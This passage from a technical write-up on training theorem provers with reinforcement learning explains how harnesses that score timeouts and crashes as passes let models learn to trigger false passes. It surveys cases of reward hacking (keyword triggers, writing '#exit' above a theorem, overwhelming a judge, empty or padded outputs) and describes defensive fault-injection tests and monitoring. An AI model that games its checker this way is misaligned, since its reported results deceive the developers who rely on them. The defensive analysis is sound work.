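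Developers differ on whether to count a timeout as the model's failure. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents in remote sandboxes, lists execution timeouts alongside lost connections as failures unrelated to the model. Ma and colleagues treat a timeout as the model's failure. Both choices can be sensible, since the model's work is more likely to be the cause when a solver runs for 30 seconds on a small program than when a remote sandbox times out.

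When the verifier crashes, Li and Li retry three times and, if it still fails, record the attempt as unsuccessful. They were comparing prompts with the model's weights fixed, so a wrong label could not affect training, and it could change the final result of a sequential condition by at most one run in 110. Their records also show how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure. In one baseline they drew 640 proofs for each of 11 problems, and the verifier still failed after the retries on three of the 7,040, all for the same problem. If the failures were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 121, so something about that problem's proofs may have been responsible. However, a single outage while the harness was working on that problem would leave the same pattern.

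When the cause of a crash is unclear, the harness can make two mistakes, which bias training in different directions. It can record a crash that the model caused as an infrastructure fault, which discards a real failure and makes the model look better than it is. It can also record an infrastructure fault as the model's failure, which may withhold a reward the model earned. The second mistake is safer, for the reasons given earlier, as long as it is rare.

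*iCoder-27B* does this with a harness that retries only the system failures its developers named in advance. Every other execution failure counts against the model. For a proof checker, the list of named failures could include a reclaimed machine, a lost connection and a worker that failed to start. The harness would retry these and leave the attempt out if the retries also failed. Heartbeat limits, wall-clock timeouts and crashes that recur when the proof is run on other machines would get zero. If an overloaded pool causes many of the timeouts, the remedy is to fix the pool, as the KAT-Coder developers did.

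A harness that leaves attempts out should count them at every step. *Explore More, Drift Less* did not, so it could not report how much data it had removed. It notes that training again with every removed attempt scored as a failure would have bounded the effect.

### Checking again with a larger budget

Rechecking the timeouts with a 600-second limit settled 92% of them, so their rewards would not have to be guessed, but doing this inside a training step would slow training considerably. About three of the roughly 36 timeouts per step did not finish even in 600 seconds. If the rechecks started after the first round of checks, almost every step would have to wait the full 600 seconds. That would lengthen a step, which already takes about 1,050 seconds, by more than half.

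One way to avoid the wait is to score the timeout as zero immediately and recheck the proof in the background. Training will have moved past that step before the recheck finishes, but a valid proof can still be added to the data for a later round of supervised training. A second attempt under the same limit uses fewer resources but helps only if a busy machine caused the delay. Milikic and colleagues allowed a second attempt when they compared the speed of their pipeline with Kimina Lean Server.

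*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) combines a retry with a penalty. It trains a model to guide Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, and gives each proof step the reward

$$R = -(1 + \beta b + \alpha t + \tau h)$$

Here $b$ penalizes steps that open up many new options, $t$ is a softer penalty for time, and $h$ applies when a step exceeds its time limit. The weights $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ set the strength of each. When a step hits the limit, the harness reruns it with a longer one. If it then succeeds, it stays in the search with the extra penalty $h$. If it times out again, the harness excludes it permanently. The model can therefore still use a slow step when it needs one, but the penalty favors faster steps. In group-relative training, a similar discount for late proofs would need the same care as the 0.02 penalty, because a single discounted proof in a group of eight valid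 ones would get an advantage of −2.65.

### Predicting the result

Milikic and colleagues tested the fourth choice, which is to predict the verdict with a language model. Their predictor has two stages:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters reads the proof and outputs "true" or "false". The predictor rejects any proof that this model considers more likely false.
2. A model with 4 billion parameters copies out each remaining proof and inserts the goals and error messages that it expects from Lean. The predictor accepts the proof if this model reaches the end without predicting an error.

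During training, the predictor runs on the same GPUs as the prover while 64 Lean workers check the same batch. After about 90 seconds, when all the predictions are ready, the harness keeps every verdict that Lean has returned and cancels the unfinished checks. It uses predictions for those candidates, but a candidate that failed the checks before compilation can't earn a reward from a prediction. Lean supplies about 43% of the results.

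To find out whether the predictions helped, the team also trained with Lean alone and a 13-second limit, which takes the same 90 seconds per batch. They tested each model on the 488 miniF2F problems with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and with 32 (pass@32). Lean checked all the final proofs.

| Source of rewards | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
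| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Lean and predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Predictions only | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |

The hybrid scheme nearly matched the 60-second limit on pass@1, and its steps were about 31% shorter. Each row after the first comes from one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. A second hybrid run reached 62.7% and 72.1%, so the scheme's advantage over the 13-second limit is less likely to be luck.

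The predictor also accepted 371 of the 463 valid proofs that had timed out, or 80%. Among attempts that Lean had finished checking, it accepted 11.6% of the invalid proofs. At that rate, it would reward about 39 of the 334 invalid proofs that had timed out, but slow proofs may be harder to judge. None of the training runs used predictions only for timeouts, so the results in the table don't show how well that would work.

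Training depends critically on the predictor's quality. Replacing the predictor with a much smaller classifier reduced pass@1 to 48.4%, below the starting model's score. Even the better predictor accepted more invalid proofs as training went on. A predicted pass does not verify the proof, so the harness should record the check as inconclusive even when it gives a reward.

Training the models for the predictor and the smaller classifier took about 740 GPU-hours, almost all of them for the predictor. The hybrid scheme saved about 130 GPU-hours per training run, so it would take about six runs to offset the 740, although other teams can now download the models. The saving would be smaller for a developer with more processors for Lean.

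### How long the limit should be

A longer time limit lets more valid proofs pass but can slow every training step. For Milikic and colleagues, Lean checking took about 40% of the step. Going from 64 workers to 96 raised throughput by less than 1%, because the slowest proofs determined when the batch finished. Ma and colleagues run their verifier while the model is still generating other attempts, so a shorter limit would not speed up their training.

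Milikic and colleagues' pass@1 was 2.6 points lower with the 13-second limit than with a 60-second limit. Kim and Yun, however, found that a longer limit was not always better when they compared 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit was the worst, because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it and the model received too few rewards. The other three did much better. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and both 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

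Kim and Yun attribute this to a bias toward short proofs. A limit discards the most complicated proofs, so training favors concise, standard ones, which they suggest generalize better to new problems. This is plausible for their models, which write Lean without reasoning in words, so a longer output means a longer proof with more places for an error. But they offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of shorter proofs from other effects of the limit.

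The two results are compatible because the provers are so different. Kim and Yun cap each response at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), while Milikic and colleagues allow 30,720. A limit of about 15 seconds may be long enough to check most valid proofs from the first kind of prover but too short for many from the second. To choose a limit, a trainer can check a sample of the starting model's proofs with a generous limit and count how many valid ones each shorter limit would cut off.

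The time limit used in the final evaluation matters too. Milikic and colleagues train with a limit of 60 seconds but allow 180 seconds on miniF2F, so a proof that takes two minutes gets no reward in training but counts as a solution in the test. That is reasonable if the aim is to favor fast proofs, but a team that cares about difficult theorems may not want to discourage slow proofs.

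## How reinforcement learning can steer proofs toward misscored failures

When a harness scores a killed check as a proof, it rewards the attempt that caused the kill, and training then makes similar attempts more common. Provers already write occasional proofs that exhaust a limit, so this can happen without any intent to exploit the harness or any information about how it works.

### How a false pass reinforces itself

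The process has four steps:

1. The model happens to write a proof that runs out of time or memory.
2. The checker returns no result, and the harness records a pass.
3. The training algorithm gives the attempt a positive group-relative advantage and raises the probability of all the text in it.
4. The model writes similar text for other theorems, so more checks end the same way and earn the same reward.

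The update in step 3 applies to the comments and the harmless opening lines as well as the tactic that used up the memory. But harmless features also appear in attempts that fail normally, so their advantages roughly cancel over many groups. Attempts that use the memory-exhausting tactic are rewarded almost every time. Training can therefore selectively reinforce a trigger (a feature that makes the harness give a false pass) even if nobody has identified it.

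These triggers fall into three broad classes: heavy search that runs out of time, very large terms that fill the memory or keep the kernel busy, and deep recursion that overflows the stack. All three can occur in honest attempts, for example when a prover finds no short argument and applies an automatic tactic to the whole goal.

The scoring rule determines which class of failure earns a reward. The fail-open rule described earlier scores a heartbeat timeout as a failure and a memory kill as a success, so training would discourage searches that Lean can stop and encourage those that get the whole process killed.

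Recall the group of eight attempts at a theorem that the model cannot yet prove, in which the harness passes one killed check. The only thing the model learns from this theorem is to write more like the attempt that crashed the checker. The advantages change as the trigger spreads through the group:

| False passes among eight attempts | Each false pass | Each ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
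| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

At first, each rare false pass gets a large reward. Later, each remaining ordinary failure gets a large penalty, even if it is a real attempt at a proof with one small gap. Once all eight attempts pass, the recorded pass rate is 100% and the group has no effect on the model, just as at the beginning, so it can't push the model back toward real proofs.

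Even a rare trigger can start this process. If 1% of attempts contain one, spread evenly over the problems, a training step with eight attempts at each of 128 problems would have about ten groups with at least one false pass.

### Why the pull is strongest on hard problems

On easier problems, a false pass gets a smaller reward because valid proofs also pass. If four of the other seven attempts are valid, the false pass gets +0.77, the same as each valid proof. If all seven are valid, it gets 0. The scoring error still matters there, because correct scoring would have given the lone failure −2.65. On an unsolved problem, the error gives the false pass a large reward when there are no valid proofs to reward as well.

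A common refinement of the training algorithm can make this worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, DAPO, that discards groups in which every attempt has the same reward. With correct scoring, this filter would discard every unsolved theorem. A single false pass keeps such a theorem in the batch, so groups with false passes make up a larger share of the remaining groups.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for false passes to gain on valid answers. Let $q$ be the share of false passes among all passes. This share grows when

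$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

$s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of valid answers, false passes and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if the change that favors valid answers over rejected ones also favors false passes over valid answers. The second term is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it grows with $q$ in a feedback loop, because false passes then supply more of the reward and so more of the update.

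In the simplest case, each kind of answer has its own independent parameter controlling its probability. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so false passes become more likely relative to valid proofs only if they already make up more than half of all passes. A rare crash would therefore become relatively less likely on a theorem that the model often proves, but on one it almost never proves, nearly every pass is false and $q$ is close to 1. A real prover uses the same parameters for every theorem, so a habit it learns on the unsolved ones can spread to theorems it could have proved.

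The derivation assumes smooth training on the average reward and a checker that never rejects a valid answer. Real training is noisier, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the threshold of one half is only a rough guide.

### When a trigger takes over

The best controlled evidence comes from arithmetic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced faults into the checker. In some runs it accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. They then measured each model's real pass@1 on new sums. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

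| Checker used in training | Real pass@1 after training |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of the wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random false passes lowered the score by only 3.4 points, even though the checker accepted half of all wrong answers. The keywords did far more damage because the model could learn to produce them. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then usually did the sum correctly, so its accuracy rose at first and then stopped improving. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote something that resembled a program and made up the output. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern.

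To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{*}$$

$S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage that a correct checker would give response $i$. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are more often right than the others in their groups. The team repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, including these four:

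| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Real reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A frequent phrase associated with wrong answers caused a collapse. A rarer phrase with almost the same conditional advantage did no harm, because the model stopped using the phrase as it learned to solve the sums. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau whether they were frequent or rare.

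Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that the loss in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the same two factors but don't multiply them. The product doesn't fit these four phrases well. It is half as large for "let me verify" as for "reason step by", yet one run ended near the accuracy of clean training and the other near zero. It is safer to consider the two factors separately when assessing a trigger.

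The trigger's reliability also affects training. When "python" earned the false pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. One model began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps. When the keyword earned the false pass half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker.

### Repeatable limits and load-dependent kills

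These experiments did not involve a proof assistant, so applying their results to timeouts and crashes is inference. A heartbeat limit stops the same proof at nearly the same point each time. If a harness scored the stopped proof as a pass, hitting the limit would work almost every time, as the keywords did in the main experiments. A kill that depends on what else is running on the machine is less reliable, like the keyword that worked only part of the time.

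An unreliable trigger could still be harmful. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result for the half-reliable keyword to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from the correct rewards and does not depend on how often the faulty checker accepts the keyword. A more likely explanation is that the models could learn to get most sums right, and because a right answer always earned the reward, doing the arithmetic eventually earned more reward than using the keyword.

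On an unsolved theorem, genuine proof attempts receive no reward. If one attempt in a group of eight contains a trigger that works only 10% of the time, its average advantage is still about +0.26, compared with −0.04 for each of the others. An unreliable trigger could therefore spread on hard theorems even if valid proofs displace it on easy ones.

The reliability of a load-dependent trigger can also change during training, whereas Egashira and colleagues kept it fixed within each run. Heavy proofs take memory from others on the same machine, so as they become more common, Linux is more likely to kill a checker and the trigger works more often. But Linux may kill the checker of an unrelated proof, as in the earlier example of the two Isabelle sessions. The false pass would then reward harmless text and weaken the link between the trigger and the reward.

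Giving each worker its own memory cap removes this second effect, because a proof that uses too much memory then usually crashes its own check. This makes crashes easier to trace, but in a fail-open harness it would also help the model learn to cause them. Fixing the scoring rule should therefore come before improving the isolation of a worker pool.

It is harder to judge whether a model can reach the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted wrong answers if their length fell within a certain interval. This flaw was hard to exploit, and in most runs the checker accepted fewer than 30% of the wrong answers throughout training. The models exploited it more successfully when the interval was wide or close to the usual length of their answers. A prover likewise has only indirect control over how long a proof takes to check, but the interval is very wide because any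 time above the limit would count.

About 3.5% of attempts timed out in the training run that Milikic and colleagues logged, which gives a rough idea of where timeouts would start. That is just below the range of 5% to 15% from which Egashira and colleagues chose their phrases. The timed-out proofs that a longer check settled were valid almost as often as the others, so the conditional advantage was probably close to zero. It is unclear from the arithmetic results what a trigger with those properties would do. The average also doesn't show what would happen on unsolved theorems, where no attempt is right and a correct checker would give no signal against the trigger.

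### The nearest evidence from training runs

No published training run shows a prover learning to cause timeouts or crashes for reward. Gupta and Joshi tabulate the training outcomes of 16 studies of faulty checkers, none of which used a proof assistant to assign the reward. But few developers publish how their checks ended, and a developer whose harness hid the failures would probably see only a rising pass rate. The lack of a published case is therefore weak evidence that this has never happened.

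Provers and program-writing models have learned to exploit other faults. LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to edit the text around its target theorem, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false passes came from proofs that Lean processed to the end. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained against the Dafny verifier that learned to exploit weak specifications. It sometimes earned the full reward by returning a helper function that gave away the answer. Dafny's verdicts were correct, but the specifications did not express what the developers wanted. The checks finished in all three examples, so the examples show that models can exploit a faulty reward, but not that they can learn to prevent a verdict.

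The closest evidence from theorem proving concerns the predicted verdicts that Milikic and colleagues used when Lean had not finished. They continued three of their hybrid training runs to step 250, each with a different predictor, and later checked the proofs with Lean. These are the shares of invalid proofs that each predictor accepted:

| Predictor | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
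| Two-stage predictor | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| Its 8-billion-parameter classifier alone | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| Much smaller classifier | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The predictors did not change during training, so the error rates rose because the proofs changed. The prover may have learned to write invalid proofs that the predictor accepts. Its invalid proofs may also have come closer to being valid, which would make them harder to judge. The first explanation is more convincing for the smallest classifier, because the prover trained with it ended up worse than it started.

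These runs also gave the prover some incentive to slow Lean down, because the predictor scored the attempts that Lean didn't finish checking, and it was more lenient. If the prover had learned to do this, the share of attempts that Lean finished in time should have fallen, but the results don't look like a steady shift toward slower proofs. The share rose from 42.8% to 43.7% with the two-stage predictor and fell from 41.9% to 40.1% with the 8-billion-parameter classifier. With the smallest classifier, it fell from 36.7% to 28.5% by step 125, then recovered to 33.4%.

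But the reward for slowness was small. When the predictions were ready, about 580 of the 1,024 checks were unfinished, and the 64 workers could have been running at most 64 of them. The rest were still queued, so a proof usually received a predicted verdict because of its place in the queue, not because it was slow. A harness that passes every timed-out check would link slowness to reward much more strongly.

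The nearest case to an overload trigger outside theorem proving comes from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in changing simulated environments. In a training experiment with an early version of its checker, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, and it accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output. The agent had learned to earn reward by making its output harder to check, although the judge was still returning verdicts rather than crashing.

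Models trained against a language-model judge have also learned to submit almost nothing. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a very small model collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs, mostly by producing empty outputs that the judge approved. A larger model exploited the same judge less. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a run in which the model drifted toward producing single characters or long stretches of gibberish. The training reward began to diverge from a stronger model's assessment only after about 450 steps.

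That paper also found that simple tricks could fool one judge in direct tests, but the model did not exploit that judge in training. The paper suggests that the model was too weak to find the tricks. If so, a harness fault that was harmless with one prover might be exploited by a stronger one.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) tested more directly how much it matters that a model can reach the rewarded behavior. They trained a model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked an action by citing the relevant features of the request. They could calculate exactly which features mattered, so they knew the true score of every explanation. One of their faulty checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and ignored superfluous ones. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, in one example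 citing eight when three were enough. The faulty checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Random errors in reading the citations weakened the learning but did not cause this padding. The damage from the faulty checker went in the same direction in all ten replication runs, although its size varied. The explanations kept a normal word count, so a developer who monitored only length would have noticed nothing. A prover could similarly pad a proof of ordinary length with steps that take a lot of computation.

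### When false passes stay constant

A checker can give many false passes without steering the model toward them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, with rewards based either on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, or on a much larger set. Some wrong programs passed the original tests. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher than the model trained on the larger set. On new tasks, scored with the larger tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind.

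False passes did not take up a growing share of the rewards, although the conditions for steering seemed to be present. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the stricter tests. On inspection, only about half of these false passes turned out to be wrong programs, because the stricter tests also had faults. Zhang found no growth in two other small models either, including in longer runs of 800 steps, although the evidence for one of them was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

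Zhang concludes that training mostly selected errors the models already made. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output when he filtered their programs through the leaky tests. The errors also stayed varied. For the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs he confirmed as wrong were different. The Dafny model's outputs, by contrast, converged on a few repeated templates as training went on.

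The difference may come from how many tasks a trigger works on. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task usually earns nothing on another, so training has no general habit to reinforce. If a harness counts every check that runs out of memory as a pass, the same kind of memory-intensive proof earns a reward on every theorem. Such a fault seems closer to the keyword experiments than to Zhang's leaky tests, though this too is inference.

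False passes from lost connections or reclaimed machines don't depend on the text of the proof, so the model can't learn to cause them. If such faults affect a steady share of checks, they should cause about as many false passes per step at the end of training as at the start. They inflate the score and add noise to the updates, but they don't favor any particular kind of proof.

If the model is learning to steer toward misscored failures, false passes become more common as it changes, and more of them share a feature that causes the failure. A rising number of killed checks doesn't establish steering, because the prover may be attempting longer proofs or the worker pool may have become overloaded for other reasons. A flat rate doesn't rule out steering either if the developers added memory or raised the limits during the run.

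Training rewards alone can't show whether some passes are false. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of problems, responses and pass labels has the same distribution whether every pass is correct or some are false, because the training algorithm receives the same rewards either way. More data from the same checker therefore doesn't help. Their proof assumes that the record contains no other information about correctness. A log of how each check ended adds such information because it shows which passes came from checks that reached no verdict.

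## Testing the harness, watching training and correcting the record

A fail-open harness scores proofs correctly as long as the checks finish, so ordinary tests with good and bad proofs won't expose the flaw. Its builder has to make checks time out, crash or run out of resources on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and see how the harness scores those proofs.

### Making checks fail on purpose

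The tests should follow the whole path from the model's text to the stored reward, because the fault may be in a client library or a retry layer that a test of the scoring function alone would skip. They also need a proof that runs long enough to interrupt. Lean's debugging tactic `sleep`, which waits for a given number of milliseconds, provides one:

```lean
theorem sq_eq_four (n : ℤ) (h : n = 2 ∨ n = -2) : n * n = 4 := by
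  sleep 600000
  rcases h with rfl | rfl <;> norm_num
```

Lean waits ten minutes and then completes a valid proof, which gives the tester time to kill the worker or cut the connection. The heartbeat limit won't stop the check, because Lean allocates almost nothing during the wait.

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Submit the theorem without `sleep` | Proved |
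| Killed worker | Send signal 9 to the worker during the wait | Inconclusive |
| Exhausted memory | Give one worker a low memory cap and submit a proof that builds a huge term | Inconclusive |
| Lost reply | Let Lean finish a valid proof, then discard its reply on the way back | Inconclusive |
| Looping step | Submit the ten-minute proof, or a tactic that loops, under a 60-second limit | Inconclusive |
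| Heartbeat limit | Set the limit so low that an ordinary proof exceeds it | Inconclusive |
| Empty result | Replace the worker with a stub that returns `{}` | Inconclusive |
| File cut short | Put Lean's `#exit` command above the theorem | Rejected |

The last fault comes from a real training run. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists nine ways its prover cheated. One was to write `#exit` above the target theorem, which tells Lean to ignore the rest of the file. Lean then finishes normally and reports no errors in the text it skipped. Since the check finished, the harness can reject the proof because the theorem is missing.

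If the harness retries lost checks, the tester should run the kill test and the lost-reply test in two versions. When the fault affects only the first attempt, the correct verdict is "proved", and the log should include both attempts. When the fault affects every attempt, the verdict should be "inconclusive".

The tester should also trigger each interruption while the harness is checking a valid proof, and again while it is checking a broken one. Neither check finishes, so both proofs should get the same verdict. If they don't, a verdict came from somewhere else, perhaps an old result file. After each fault, the tester should send a valid proof and then a broken one to the same worker. If the harness matches late replies to the wrong proof, the broken proof will pass.

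Tests of the scoring rule alone are still worth having because they take milliseconds and can cover many malformed replies:

```python
for reply in [None, {}, [], "", {"env": 1}, {"messages": []},
              {"message": "internal error"}]:
    assert score(request, reply) == ("inconclusive", 0)
```

Here `score` returns a verdict and a reward. The list includes `{"env": 1}`, which a valid proof can produce but which isn't enough evidence on its own.

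### Broken proofs and looping steps

Isabelle Pool Server returns flags that distinguish "nothing failed" from "the theorem is proved". Ren and Li tested these flags against an independent reference, a batch build that checks the whole file from scratch in a new Isabelle process. They submitted 200 theorems from one of Isabelle's standard libraries in four forms each, three of them broken, and ran a batch build for every form. They added the library's 93 complete theories as further valid cases.

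| Text submitted | Checks | Pool server | Batch build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof replaced by `sorry` | 200 | Accepted 0 | Accepted 0 |
| Last closing step removed | 200 | Accepted 0 | Accepted 0 |
| Name of one fact made undefined | 197 | Accepted 0 | Accepted 0 |
| Proof unchanged | 200 | Accepted 200 | Accepted 200 |
| Whole theory unchanged | 93 | Accepted 93 | Accepted 93 |

The figure is 197 because three of the proofs named no fact that could be made undefined. The two methods agreed on all 890 checks. The 293 valid cases matter as much as the 597 broken ones, because a service that rejected everything would also have caught every broken proof.

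Of the 100 steps that Ren and Li designed to loop, 50 repeatedly rewrote a sum by swapping its terms, and 50 used the proof method `metis` to try to derive a false goal from up to 56 facts. The twelve steps that failed immediately were all rewriting steps, so the other 38 and all 50 `metis` steps reached the 5-second budget. Ren and Li then repeated 18 of the looping steps with a 30-second budget and four with a 120-second budget, and the service stopped every one on time. In a test with eight workers, up to seven loops ran simultaneously, and the median speed of the other workers' proofs did not change.

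Ren and Li kept a separate count of the twelve steps that failed at once, and a fault-injection suite should likewise keep a separate count of trials in which the intended fault never occurred. If a tester means to kill a worker but the proof finishes first, the trial doesn't test how the harness handles a kill. The suite should confirm from the operating system or the log that the fault occurred before it counts the trial.

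### What a run of clean tests can establish

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and sees no false pass. If the true rate of false passes is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% upper confidence bound for Ren and Li's 597 broken proofs is 0.5% if the trials count as independent. But the broken proofs came from damaging the same 200 proofs in three ways, so a more cautious bound is 1.5% for each kind of damage. Neither bound covers killed workers or lost replies, which these checks did not include.

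Independence is even harder to achieve in fault injection. A harness whose exception handler returns `True` passes every killed check, so the first kill exposes it and 999 more add nothing. If the harness handles the first kill correctly, another 999 at the same point in the same proof mostly run the same lines of code again. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with an effective number of trials:

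$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of repeats of each fault and $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Ten faults with 100 repeats each make 1,000 trials. If these were independent, the bound would be 0.3%. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are equivalent to about 20 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 14%. With $\rho = 1$ they are equivalent to ten, and the bound is 26%. The correction is only a rough guide, because nobody knows $\rho$ for a harness in advance.

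Repeats do help with faults that depend on timing, such as a reply that arrives just as the client gives up. For these faults, the tester should randomize the proof, the moment of the fault, the worker and the load in each trial. A thousand such trials without a false pass would put an upper limit of about one false pass every nine steps on a harness with 36 timeouts per training step, like the academic run described earlier. This limit holds only if the faults in training resemble those in the tests.

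### Two scoring rules on the same replies

Fault injection finds only the failures that someone thinks to cause. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) widens the search by automatically generating many wrong responses and running two checkers on each, one deliberately faulty and one strict. Any response that the faulty checker accepts and the strict one rejects is a possible false pass. Ray applied this method to arithmetic answers, calls to software tools, and short Python programs, but none of the tests used a proof assistant.

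The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Since Ray wrote the faults himself, these rates don't show how common such faults are in practice. The effects of individual repairs are more useful. The faulty program checker treated printed text as proof that a function had returned the right value. Removing that rule cut its false passes from 55% to 26% of the wrong programs, and adding hidden tests cut them to zero.

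Ray also measured how fast a search with no knowledge of the checker finds a fault. The search drew from a fixed pool of response templates and found a rewarded wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four in all 100. The pool already contained suitable templates, so a language model might need more queries, but a training run makes thousands in a single step.

A checker can get a perfect score on wrong inputs by failing to process them. The validation library jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool requests, but only because it could not parse any of them. Ray therefore reports coverage, the share of responses that a checker managed to process, beside the error rates. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of programs that check Lean proofs, likewise gives a checker no credit for a rejection if it crashes or times out on an invalid proof, and records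 that it "declined" the test. In November 2026 the arena's downloadable test suite had 97 invalid and 140 valid proofs, and Lean's official kernel rejected every invalid one. The suite consists of proofs exported from Lean, so a harness builder can use it to test a second kernel and the code around it, but not the REPL's replies.

The version of Ray's method that takes the least compute for a proof harness is to apply two scoring rules, such as the earlier functions `passed` and `verdict`, to stored replies, because Lean doesn't have to run again. Every reply that only `passed` accepts is worth inspecting. Both rules are applied to the same reply, though, so they can both be wrong if a damaged worker wrote a false one. Ray similarly notes that his strict checkers are stand-ins for the truth and have been right only on the cases he generated.

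### Planting statements that have no proof

After the discovery of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false passes, SafeVerify's developer, GasStationManager (2025), proposed in *A more robust RL pipeline?* adding statements known to be false to the training problems to detect faults during training. These statements have no valid proof, so any pass reveals a fault, however the check ended. In a variant, developers include both a statement and its negation and look for cases where both pass. They don't need to know which is true, so this works for hard and plausible statements, but it misses a fault that affects only one of the pair.

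Jason Rute objected that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false, although it might try if the falsehood is less clear. He thought DeepSeek's model may have mistaken its faulty step for legitimate reasoning. The objection seems weaker for crashes. A model that applies a heavy automatic tactic to a false goal can run out of time or memory whether or not it has a plausible argument, and Ren and Li chose false goals to make `metis` loop.

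GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model they catch with a planted statement, the remaining models may be those that exploit the checker everywhere except on planted statements. He didn't know whether this was realistic. It would require developers to leave the checker unrepaired and train again, perhaps several times. They can avoid most of the risk by repairing the checker the first time they catch a model exploiting it. They should also exclude planted statements from the model's updates, because a false pass on one would otherwise reinforce the exploit it was meant to reveal.

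The test takes fairly little compute. If each training step includes ten planted statements with eight attempts at each, those attempts make up about 8% of a step with 1,024 attempts. If 1% of attempts contain a trigger, the chance of at least one false pass per step is about 55%.

### What to plot during training

The most important chart needs no statistics. It counts attempts by how the check ended and by the reward they received. If only proved theorems should earn a reward, every other ending should have a count of zero in the rewarded column, and a single exception is a reason to stop the run. (A harness that rewards predicted verdicts needs a separate column for them.)

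The other charts show the share of attempts with each ending at every training step, so that a change in memory kills, for example, is visible even when lost connections are much more common. With an average of 36 timeouts per step, chance alone would typically move the count by about six in either direction. But timeouts cluster, because eight attempts at one problem tend to be similar and an outage affects many checks at once, so the count varies more than that. The alarm threshold should therefore be based on the variation in earlier steps.

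Splitting the charts by difficulty matters because the incentive to exploit a fault is strongest on problems the model can't solve. Suppose these problems make up a quarter of all attempts. If their timeout rate rises from 3.5% to 11% while the rate on the other problems falls from 3.5% to 1%, the overall rate stays at 3.5%. Each problem's difficulty should be based on the starting model's success rate under a strict check, since false passes can make a hard problem look easy later in training.

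When the rate of timeouts, crashes or resource exhaustion rises, two small experiments can distinguish a change in the proofs from a change in the machines. The harness can regularly check a fixed set of old proofs on the live pool of machines, and rerun a sample of recent unfinished checks on an idle machine with the original limits.

| Observation | Suggests overload | Suggests steering |
|---|---|---|
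| Old proofs on the live pool | More of them fail to finish | They finish as before |
| Recent unfinished proofs on an idle machine | Most now finish | Most reach the same limit again |
| Difficulty | Easy and hard problems are both affected | The rise starts on unsolved problems |
| Timing | The rise follows memory use and queue length | The rise follows training steps at any load |
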